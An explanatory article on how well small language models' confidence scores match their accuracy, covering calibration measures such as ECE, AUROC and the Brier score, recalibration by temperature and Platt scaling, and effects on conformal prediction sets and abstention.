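# Confidence calibration in small language models and its effect on conformal prediction sets

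## What are confidence scores and prediction sets, and why do small models need them?

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. A prediction set is a group of candidate answers that a system gives instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds these sets and aims for them to contain the correct answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90% of the time. Confidence scores and prediction sets both help a user decide whether to act on the model's output or look elsewhere. Users face that decision most often with small language models, which run on people's own laptops and phones and make more mistakes than large ones.

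### One question, worked through

Suppose someone asks a small model which planet has the hottest surface: (A) Mercury, (B) Venus, (C) Earth or (D) Mars. The correct answer is Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat, but a weak model could easily choose Mercury because it is closer to the Sun.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the last steps of the computation: the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. Applying it to the four answer letters alone, and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary,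 gives the option probabilities. With some illustrative scores, they come out like this:

| Option | Raw score | Option probability |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mercury | 3.0 | 47% |
| B. Venus | 2.8 | 38% |
| C. Earth | 1.5 | 10% |
| D. Mars | 0.7 | 5% |

A system that has to give one answer picks Mercury and is wrong. Conformal prediction instead uses the model's probabilities on a batch of questions with known answers to set a cutoff, then keeps every option whose probability is above it. If the cutoff is 20%, the prediction set is Mercury and Venus, which includes the correct answer but leaves the user to choose. If the cutoff is 4%, the set holds all four options and the user has learned nothing. A system that answers only when the set holds a single option would abstain in both cases, either declining to answer or passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

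Papers on these methods use "coverage" in two ways, which causes confusion. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas et al.) uses it for the share of questions whose prediction set contains the correct answer, which is better called set coverage. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) uses it for the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining, which is the answer rate. A system that always returned all four options would have a set coverage of 100% and an answer rate of zero.

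### What counts as a small model

A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. There is no agreed size below which a model counts as small. Shorinwa and colleagues call the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 the small variant and the 70-billion version the large one. But in August 2026 Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* reported that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on consumer hardware. In practice, a model is small if it fits on a machine its user owns, and the maximum size that fits keeps changing. Studies of confidence in small models mostly use models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

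The limit moves partly because of quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. At the common 16 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 28 gigabytes. Shen ran eleven quantized models of up to that size on one MacBook Air with 32 gigabytes of memory, and their files took up between 0.4 and 9.0 gigabytes. Rounding the parameters also shifts the model's output probabilities a little, so confidence figures measured on a quantized build are specific to that build. Shen lists using a single quantization scheme as a limitation of the study.

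Most of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. This is a weaker condition than being open source, which by the standard definition also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided that information. The weights are enough for measuring confidence, because someone who runs a model locally can read its next-token probabilities directly. A company that hosts a model behind a text interface may not expose them.

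Several families of small models were current in late 2026. Google's is Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* describes as the developer's most capable open line. The release announcement, Google's *Gemma 4*, lists four sizes, the smallest two of which, E2B and E4B, are for devices such as phones. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops in June. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", so the name refers to 2 billion effective parameters, but NobodyWho's *Our Selection*, a catalogue of models for local use, lists the model with 5.1 billion parameters. The same catalogue lists IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, released in April 2026, as a 2.1-gigabyte download for smartphones.

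On November 30, the research institute Ai2 released five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says that the training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints are also public. By early December, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba had begun publishing its Qwen4 family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including a quantized model with 35 billion parameters, which is at the upper edge of "small".

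The Olmicro models are base models, trained only to continue text. Most models that people talk to have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, so that they answer a question instead of, for example, following it with more questions. A base model still provides a probability for each answer option, but asking it how sure it is will probably not produce a usable reply.

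Research on confidence lags behind model releases. Shen's paper, from August 2026, covers Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Gemma 3, all at least a generation old by then. Its mathematical results apply to any model, but its percentages may not hold for the newer families.

### Why weak models get deployed, and why abstaining matters for them

Shen gives three reasons for running a small model: the data are confidential and have to stay on private infrastructure, the device has no connection, or the budget cannot bear a paid call to a large model for every query. Mozilla's report has a good example of the second. East African farmers who grow cassava can photograph a leaf and learn what is wrong with the plant even where there is no network, because the model runs on the phone itself. (That model reads images, but the reasoning is the same for text.)

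Users also get the weakest models under these conditions. Shen tested the eleven models on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are hard because common misconceptions make wrong options look right. On ARC-Challenge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 91.8% right and the 0.5-billion-parameter version got 33.7%, not far above guessing. On TruthfulQA, they got 78.5% and 22.4%, the latter slightly below guessing. A good rule for abstaining would be a refinement for the larger model, but the smaller one is wrong so often that it is hardly usable without such a rule.

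Small models, like larger ones, state high confidence in their answers. When Shen asked for a confidence figure with each answer, the median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tasks.

Abstaining is also harder in these settings. A phone with no signal cannot send a question to a larger model, and a hospital that keeps its records in-house may not be allowed to. The system can then only refer the question to a person or leave it unanswered. It therefore needs to abstain often enough to avoid passing on hundreds of errors, but not so often that it loses most of the benefit of a local model.

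### Where a confidence score comes from

Option probabilities are the confidence scores that take the least computation to get if you have the model's weights. The model already computes them when it answers, so they need only one pass through the network and no extra text. They require a list of options to choose from and access to the model's internal numbers, which Shen notes is often missing in deployed systems. Because the option probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, they don't show whether the model put most of its probability on tokens other than A, B, C and D.

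Verbalized confidence is a confidence score that the model generates as part of its text output. Shen prompted each model for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, in a fixed format. This method works through any text interface and needs only one short reply, which took between 0.14 and 2.55 seconds on average, depending on the model. However, the scores are coarse. Each model and task pair produced only about 20 distinct values on average across hundreds of questions, so many answers tied. The smallest models can also fail to produce a score. Ten of the eleven models followed the format more than 96% of the time, but Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters did so for only 27.7% of questions, and even a more forgiving parser recovered a confidence value for only 71.6%.

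The stated confidence can also be wrong. Shorinwa and colleagues show a model that gives a definite answer about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. When asked how confident it is, the model outputs "100% confident", but the answer fails a fact-check.

The third source is agreement among repeated samples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes generating several answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree. If seven runs out of ten give Venus, the confidence in Venus is 70%. This method needs only the model's text output, but the model must pick its tokens with some randomness, because otherwise every run would normally return the same answer. The computation grows with the number of runs. Ten samples from a model that needs 2.55 seconds per question take about 25 seconds on a laptop that handles them one at a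 time, and the score can change only in steps of ten percentage points. Agreement also can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has firmly learned the Mercury misconception will answer Mercury in all ten runs.

Shorinwa and colleagues describe a fourth family of methods, which look for signs of uncertainty in the network's internal workings. These methods need full access to the model and some knowledge of how to interpret it.

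### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be bad in more than one way, and the differences decide what anyone can do about it.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

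A model can have any one of these without the others. If a model gets 70% of its questions right and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. A model that is wrong half the time, and reports 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, is very badly calibrated. But a user who noticed the pattern could accept only the answers above 97% and never accept a wrong one.

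This happens in practice with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In Shen's tests, it answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so sorting its answers by stated confidence would barely have separated the wrong ones from the right ones. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was lower, at 67.1%, but its confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.640.

### Does miscalibration make the sets large?

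A common argument holds that small models are overconfident, that this miscalibration enlarges their prediction sets, and that large sets force the system to abstain. Large sets do force abstention in any system that answers only when the set has one member, but the claim that miscalibration enlarges the sets is much less certain.

Campos and colleagues write that the size of the sets depends on the underlying model and on the score that the method uses to judge each candidate. Miscalibration could affect set size through that score. But in the question about planets, tripling all four raw scores raises Mercury from 47% to 64%, lowers Venus to 35%, and leaves Earth and Mars together below 1%. The model becomes much more confident but is just as wrong as before, because the options stay in the same order. The 20% cutoff also changes, because it comes from the same model's probabilities on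 other questions, which have changed too. We have to work out and measure whether the two changes cancel out.

Large prediction sets have two other possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge to answer the questions, in which case a set has to be large to include the correct answer. Or its confidence scores may not separate the questions it can answer from those it can't, so the same cutoff has to be used for both. The cause matters in practice because, if the scores are only on the wrong scale, a correction with one or two fitted numbers could shrink the sets with very little computation. But if the model scores Mercury above Venus when asked which is hotter, no rescaling that keeps the options in order will put Venus first.

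## How is calibration measured, and what do the measures miss?

A correction with one or two fitted parameters can help only if the scale of the confidence scores is wrong, so the scale should be measured separately from accuracy and discrimination. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is easy to compute but easy to misread, because a useless confidence score can have a perfect ECE and the same answers can have several different ECEs.

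### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Researchers check calibration on groups of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong, which cannot show whether 70% was the right confidence. For a reliability diagram, they sort a model's answers into bins by confidence (60–70%, 70–80% and so on) and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

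ECE turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum is over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. Shen uses ten bins of equal width. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) uses fifteen. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, but comparing its average confidence with its overall accuracy usually does.

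### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C gives the same answers as B but raises each 0.9 to 0.99 and each 0.3 to 0.8.

A and B both have an ECE of zero because each confidence value matches the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence. C's confidence differs from its accuracy by 9 points on half of the questions and by 50 points on the other half, so its ECE is 0.295.

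As a formula, AUROC is:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

Model B has 60 right and 40 wrong answers, which form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,575 pairs, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one has 0.3. Another 750 pairs are ties, which count half, and in the last 75 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125. Model C has the same AUROC because its answers are in the same order of confidence. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

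Two other measures need no bins, because they score each answer separately. With c for the confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Both are also strictly proper, meaning the expected score is best only when the confidence equals the true probability of being right. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum, while a wrong answer at 0.6 adds 0.36 and 0.92. A wrong answer at 100% makes the log loss infinite, which is a problem for verbalized confidence because models often output 100.

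| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Model C | 0.295 | 0.8125 | 0.279 | 0.83 |

ECE doesn't distinguish A from B, although a user of B could keep only the answers with 0.9 confidence and be right nine times out of ten. C has the same AUROC as B, but 35 of the 50 answers to which it assigns 0.8 confidence are wrong. A user who took that 0.8 literally would expect only 10 to be wrong.

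### What recalibration can change

The Brier score reacts to both kinds of fault, and a little algebra separates them. Take all the answers with confidence p, and let q be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) averages this over all the confidence values and arrives at the standard decomposition:

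Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here w is the share of answers at each confidence value and a is the overall accuracy. The first term, reliability, is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. The second, resolution, is large when accuracy differs widely between confidence values. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the same split to questions with more than two possible outcomes.

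Uncertainty is 0.24 for all three models. Model A has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score stays at 0.24. Model B has a resolution of 0.09, which lowers its score to 0.15. Model C has the same resolution but a reliability error of 0.129, which raises its score to 0.279. Model C fails the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), which counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Its raw forecasts score worse than a constant forecast of 0.6, even though they contain enough information to reconstruct Model B.

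A recalibration map replaces each confidence value with another. If answers given 0.99 confidence are right 90% of the time and answers given 0.8 are right 30% of the time, mapping 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the reliability term to zero. Resolution stays the same because the same answers are still grouped together and the same share of each group is right. Uncertainty stays the same because no answer has changed. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate calibration error as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would improve the score. Shen proves that any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged.

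A recalibration map can also destroy resolution. If it sends both of Model B's confidence values to 0.6, the result is Model A. The ECE stays at zero, but the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.24. So a low ECE after recalibration is weak evidence that the confidence is useful. Mariya reports a similar result for Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model for Arabic built on Llama 2. Recalibration lowered its ECE on Arabic medical questions to 0.042, but its AUROC was only 0.579.

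Temperature scaling can change AUROC slightly when the confidence is the top option's probability. Shen's proof is about a single number per answer, whereas temperature scaling of option probabilities divides the raw scores of all the options by the same number. This keeps the options in order within a question but can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose that one question has top probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, with almost nothing on the other two options, and another has a top probability of 0.72, with the rest split evenly among the other three. A temperature of 2 lowers the first question's top probability to about 0.50 and the second's to 0.48, so the first question now has the higher confidence.

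### Ten open models on clinical questions

The difference between Models B and C also appears in real models. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) gave 1,810 four-option clinical questions to ten open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their best confidence score came from sampling each model's answer to every question ten times, with the options reshuffled each time. The score was the entropy of the chosen options, which is zero if all ten answers agree and highest if they are spread evenly.

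The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC and was among the worst calibrated. In a second run with more randomness in the sampling it came third on AUROC, and the pattern was much the same. Four of the ten models from that run show how far the measures can disagree:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
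| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

The biomedical model had the lowest ECE of all ten models but only the eighth-highest AUROC, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest AUROC and the worst ECE. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 42.2% of questions correctly. Stating 42.2% confidence for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.244, and its actual score was about 0.09 lower. The biomedical model's score was about 0.05 lower than its own constant baseline, so Llama 3.2 3B's confidence was more informative despite its larger calibration error.

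AUROC also depends on the confidence score used, not only on the model. When Shen used verbalized confidence, the same Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.533 on ARC-Challenge and 0.468 on TruthfulQA, both close to chance. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but Testoni and Calixto also found that most methods without repeated sampling did badly on both calibration and discrimination. Part of the reason may be that the answer options are reshuffled between repeated runs. A model that doesn't know the answer and favours one letter will then pick a different option in each run, and this disagreement indicates that it is guessing.

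*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a later study of medical questions about images, found the same separation between discrimination and calibration in a commercial model, GPT-4.1-Mini. The model had a competitive AUROC, but its ECE was above 0.39 with every method tried. The paper recommends using the score with the best discrimination to set an abstention threshold, and the one with the best calibration to show a clinician a confidence figure.

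### Why the same answers can have different ECEs

Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 62% and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 68% and gets 25 right. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With a bin boundary at 65%, each group is off by 18 points and the ECE is 0.18. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin in this way.

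Bin placement matters most when confidence values are bunched. With four options, the largest option probability can't be below 0.25, so the lowest two of ten equal-width bins are always empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses bins with equal numbers of answers, and sets the number of bins by a formula that gives 11 for 1,000 questions.

Verbalized confidence is even more bunched. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that each model's three most common confidence values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. They tested LLaMA-4-Maverick on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and calculated ECE in three ways from the same answers and confidence values. It was 0.115 with ten equal-width bins, 0.145 with twenty, and 0.078 with ten bins containing equal numbers of responses. LLaMA-4-Maverick is far larger than the models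 Shen studied, but the small models also used only about 20 distinct values, so their ECEs probably depend on the bins in a similar way.

ECE also depends on the number of questions. It adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so random deviations do not cancel out. With 200 questions split evenly into ten bins and a true accuracy of around 70%, chance alone moves a bin's observed accuracy about eight points from its true value on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08. With 2,000 questions, it would be about 0.03.

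In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a million samples of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated model and showed that calibration error was overestimated. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the overestimate can differ between models, so comparing two models on the same questions doesn't necessarily remove it.

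Several newer estimators reduce these problems:

- Debiased ECE estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce in each bin and subtracts it. Kumar and colleagues do this by simulating random draws around each bin's observed accuracy.
- The sweep estimator from Roelofs and colleagues uses equal-sized bins and keeps adding more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence really does go with higher accuracy, which is doubtful for models with an AUROC near 0.5.
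- Smooth ECE has no bins. It averages the difference between correctness and confidence over neighbouring confidence values, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the width of the neighbourhood is set automatically.
- V-ECE fits a recalibration map on one part of the data and measures the improvement on another part. Berta and colleagues show that the result is, on average, no higher than the true error, so it avoids the upward bias of ordinary ECE.

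The choice of estimator can affect which recalibration method is selected. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on ten image classifiers. Ordinary ECE led to the same selection as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three of the ten, and the sweep estimator did so for seven.

Better estimators still need a lot of data. In the same paper's simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, the miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected. Many tests of small models have a few hundred questions. These figures are only a rough guide for ordinary ECE, because they use a squared version of the error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the squared error can be guaranteed accurate on a finite sample. Even a perfect estimator would give Models A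 and B the same result, because their true calibration errors are both zero.

### The options below the top one

The measures described so far assess only the model's confidence in its top answer. Conformal prediction sets also depend on the probabilities of the other options, which can be wrong even when the model is perfectly calibrated on its top answer.

Suppose a model gives its four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 on every question, and its top answer is right 60% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is zero, however often each of the other options is correct. If the second option is correct on 30% of the questions, the other probabilities are calibrated too, and a set of the top two options contains the correct answer 90% of the time. If the three lower options are instead each correct on about 13% of the questions, the top two contain the correct answer only 73% of the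 time and the top three 87%, so a set needs all four options to reach 90%. The sets are larger in the second case because the model can't rank its second, third and fourth choices, and top-answer measures don't detect this.

Measures that cover all the options do differ between the two cases. Berta and colleagues describe a version of the calibration error that adds up the gaps for every option. In this example it is zero in the first case and 0.33 in the second. The Brier score also has an all-option form, which *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes as the sum of each option's Brier score. It is 0.545 in the first case and 0.628 in the second.

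This form runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with the Brier scores above. A uniform guess over four options scores 0.75. Mariya found that the raw option probabilities of both models tested, in both languages, scored worse than a uniform guess. All the accuracies were above chance, but overconfidence worsened the scores more than that accuracy improved them.

Papers mostly report calibration only for the top answer because the full set of probabilities is hard to bin. Four probabilities that sum to one have three free values, and cutting each of those into ten intervals makes 220 possible cells, more than the 200 questions in Shen's calibration sets. Checking each option's probabilities separately is easier, but it can miss errors that appear only in certain combinations of probabilities.

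### Traps in letter-scored tests

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests that score only the letter of the chosen option, and all of the measures above treat that letter as the model's actual answer.

Rescaling the option probabilities hides any probability that the model gives to anything other than the option letters. Mariya checked this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 English questions. The letters held all of the probability with two ways of ending the prompt, 88.8% with a stray space at the end, and only 26.3% with another ending. In that last case, the option probabilities describe a reply that the model would seldom give.

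The alphabet used for the answer letters can have the same effect. Jais often answered Arabic questions with Arabic letters, so the Latin letters received only 47.6% of the probability on average. Counting both alphabets raised this to 92.6% and changed the predicted answer on 1,746 of the 4,927 questions (35%). The summary figures gave little sign of this scoring problem, since accuracy only rose from 29.7% to 30.8%, AUROC fell from 0.592 to 0.579, and ECE hardly changed.

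A bias toward one answer letter is another problem. With both alphabets counted, Jais picked C on 60% of the Arabic questions, although the correct answers were spread almost evenly over A to D. Part of its confidence in C was therefore unrelated to the option's content. This bias is harder to notice when the answer key is uneven. In the English questions, from the medical exam collection MedMCQA, A was correct 33.7% of the time. Jais's accuracy of 36.9% was well above the 25% chance level but only about three points above the score from always answering A.

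Shen found that in the single-answer multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA used in the study, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always answered A would have scored 100%, and any model with a bias toward A would have looked more accurate than it was. The ordering could distort measured calibration just as much, because if such a model stated 95% confidence, its inflated accuracy would hide its overconfidence.

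Shen shuffled the options of every question into a reproducible order before running any model. Afterwards the correct answer was A in 203 questions, B in 223, C in 200 and D in 191, and always choosing A scored 24.8%. Counting how often each letter is correct takes a few lines of code and no model runs, so it is worth doing before trusting any letter-scored result on TruthfulQA.

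## How miscalibrated are small models, and what can be corrected after training?

Small models' confidence can exceed their accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. In most of the models that Shen tested, a correction with two fitted numbers removed most of this gap. A correction with one fitted number failed on the weakest models, and a short proof shows why it had to fail. Neither correction makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

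### Eleven models and two tests

Shen measured verbalized confidence in eleven instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion. Each model answered 1,471 questions from ARC-Challenge and 817 from TruthfulQA, for a total of 25,168 predictions. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions from each test and kept the rest for evaluation. Answers without a readable confidence figure counted towards accuracy but not calibration.

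The Qwen2.5 models cover the whole range of sizes:

| Parameters | Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | ARC | 33.7% | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 1.5B | ARC | 66.5% | 0.492 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.495 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
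| 3B | ARC | 75.0% | 0.554 | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 3B | TruthfulQA | 59.0% | 0.537 | 0.389 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| 7B | ARC | 87.9% | 0.579 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 7B | TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.581 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 14B | ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| 14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |

The other two families follow the same pattern. Across all 22 combinations of model and test, the worst raw ECE was 0.687, for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge, and AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655.

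Larger models are better calibrated because they are more accurate, while their stated confidence hardly changes. Median confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every size. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rises by 56 points from the smallest Qwen2.5 to the largest, and raw ECE falls by 50 points. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence would be about 86% for the smallest model and 91% for the largest. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge is the only case where a larger model had a higher raw ECE than a smaller one in the same family. It was more accurate than the 1.5-billion version, but its average confidence had risen even more.

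This makes the raw ECE of stated confidence fairly predictable. For 21 of the 22 combinations, 0.9 minus accuracy is within ten points of the measured ECE. The wording of the prompt seems to matter little. When Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt, accuracy changed by at most four points and median confidence stayed between 90% and 95%.

### Three ways to correct a stated confidence

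Each of the three corrections in the table learns from questions with known answers and then replaces every stated confidence with another number. Two of them work on log-odds:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of 2.94. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, T:

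corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. With T = 2, 95% becomes 81%. Shen searched for the T between 0.1 and 100 that gave the lowest ECE on the 200 calibration questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the best value was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which barely changes confidence, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which turns 95% into 58%.

The right temperature therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. Across the 14 combinations of model and test where the fitted temperature was below the search's upper limit, using one shared temperature left an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting a separate temperature for each test reduced this only to 0.155, but fitting one for each combination reduced it to 0.072. Anyone who deploys a small model needs labelled questions from their own task to fit the temperature.

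Platt scaling adds an offset:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an offset b by logistic regression on the calibration questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where b is zero, in which case a is 1/T for temperature T.

Isotonic regression corrects confidence values using observed accuracy, without assuming a fixed formula. Wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring groups of answers and gives them their joint accuracy, repeating this until accuracy never falls. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence and gets 40%, 60% and 50% of them right. Accuracy falls between the top two groups, so merging them gives corrected values of 40%, 55% and 55%.

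Merging confidence values leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's data, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct values to 5.3 on average, and in the worst cases to one, so answers could no longer be ranked by confidence. Platt scaling had a positive slope in all 22 cases, so it kept every value distinct and in the same order. Shen therefore used Platt scaling for the later experiments, although the two methods had similar ECEs.

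In Shen's study, Platt scaling had lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 cases, tied in one and was slightly worse in six, although Shen writes that it was better throughout. Its advantage is large only for the weakest models. All three corrections made ECE slightly worse for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge, where the model was already well calibrated. A correction fitted to 200 questions also fits some of their random variation, which adds error, and here it had little miscalibration to remove.

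### Why one temperature is not enough

The failures of temperature scaling follow from its formula. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always above one half, but its accuracy is below one half.

1. A confidence above one half has positive log-odds. Dividing by a positive T leaves them positive, and the sigmoid of a positive number is above one half. Every corrected confidence is therefore still above one half, and so is the average.
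2. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, it is at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.
3. Together these give:

ECE ≥ average corrected confidence − accuracy > ½ − accuracy

The smallest Qwen2.5 answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so the lower bound on its ECE after temperature scaling is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276. The measured ECE was 0.283. The temperature search had reached its limit of T = 100, which turns a stated confidence of 95% into 50.7%, and a higher T could only have moved the average confidence slightly closer to one half.

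Eight of the 22 combinations reached that limit. Five were within one point of their bound, and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it. One possible reason is answers with a stated confidence of 100%. Their log-odds are infinite, so a program has to replace 100% with a slightly lower value before dividing by T. If it uses 99.99%, the corrected confidence at T = 100 is still 52.3%.

Platt scaling is not subject to this bound because its offset can move confidence past one half. For example, with an illustrative slope of 0.1 and offset of −1.54, a stated 95% becomes 22% and a stated 80% becomes 20%. The smallest Qwen2.5 needs a correction of about this size on TruthfulQA, where Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.060. But its AUROC stayed at 0.477, so although the corrected confidences show that the model is usually wrong, they don't help a user identify which answers are right.

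The bound applies to a single stated confidence. Temperature scaling applied to the probabilities of four options moves them all toward 25% as T grows. In the question about planets, T = 5 lowers Mercury from 47% to 30%, well under one half, but Mercury remains the top option. The floor for four options is therefore ¼ − accuracy, which is positive only if the model does worse than guessing.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the option probabilities of Vicuna 7B, an older chat model, on questions from three multiple-choice tests. The model answered 43.4% correctly. Temperature scaling of the option scores reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.060. If the model had instead stated a confidence above one half for every answer, temperature scaling could not have brought ECE below 0.066, because it cannot move a confidence from above one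 half to below it.

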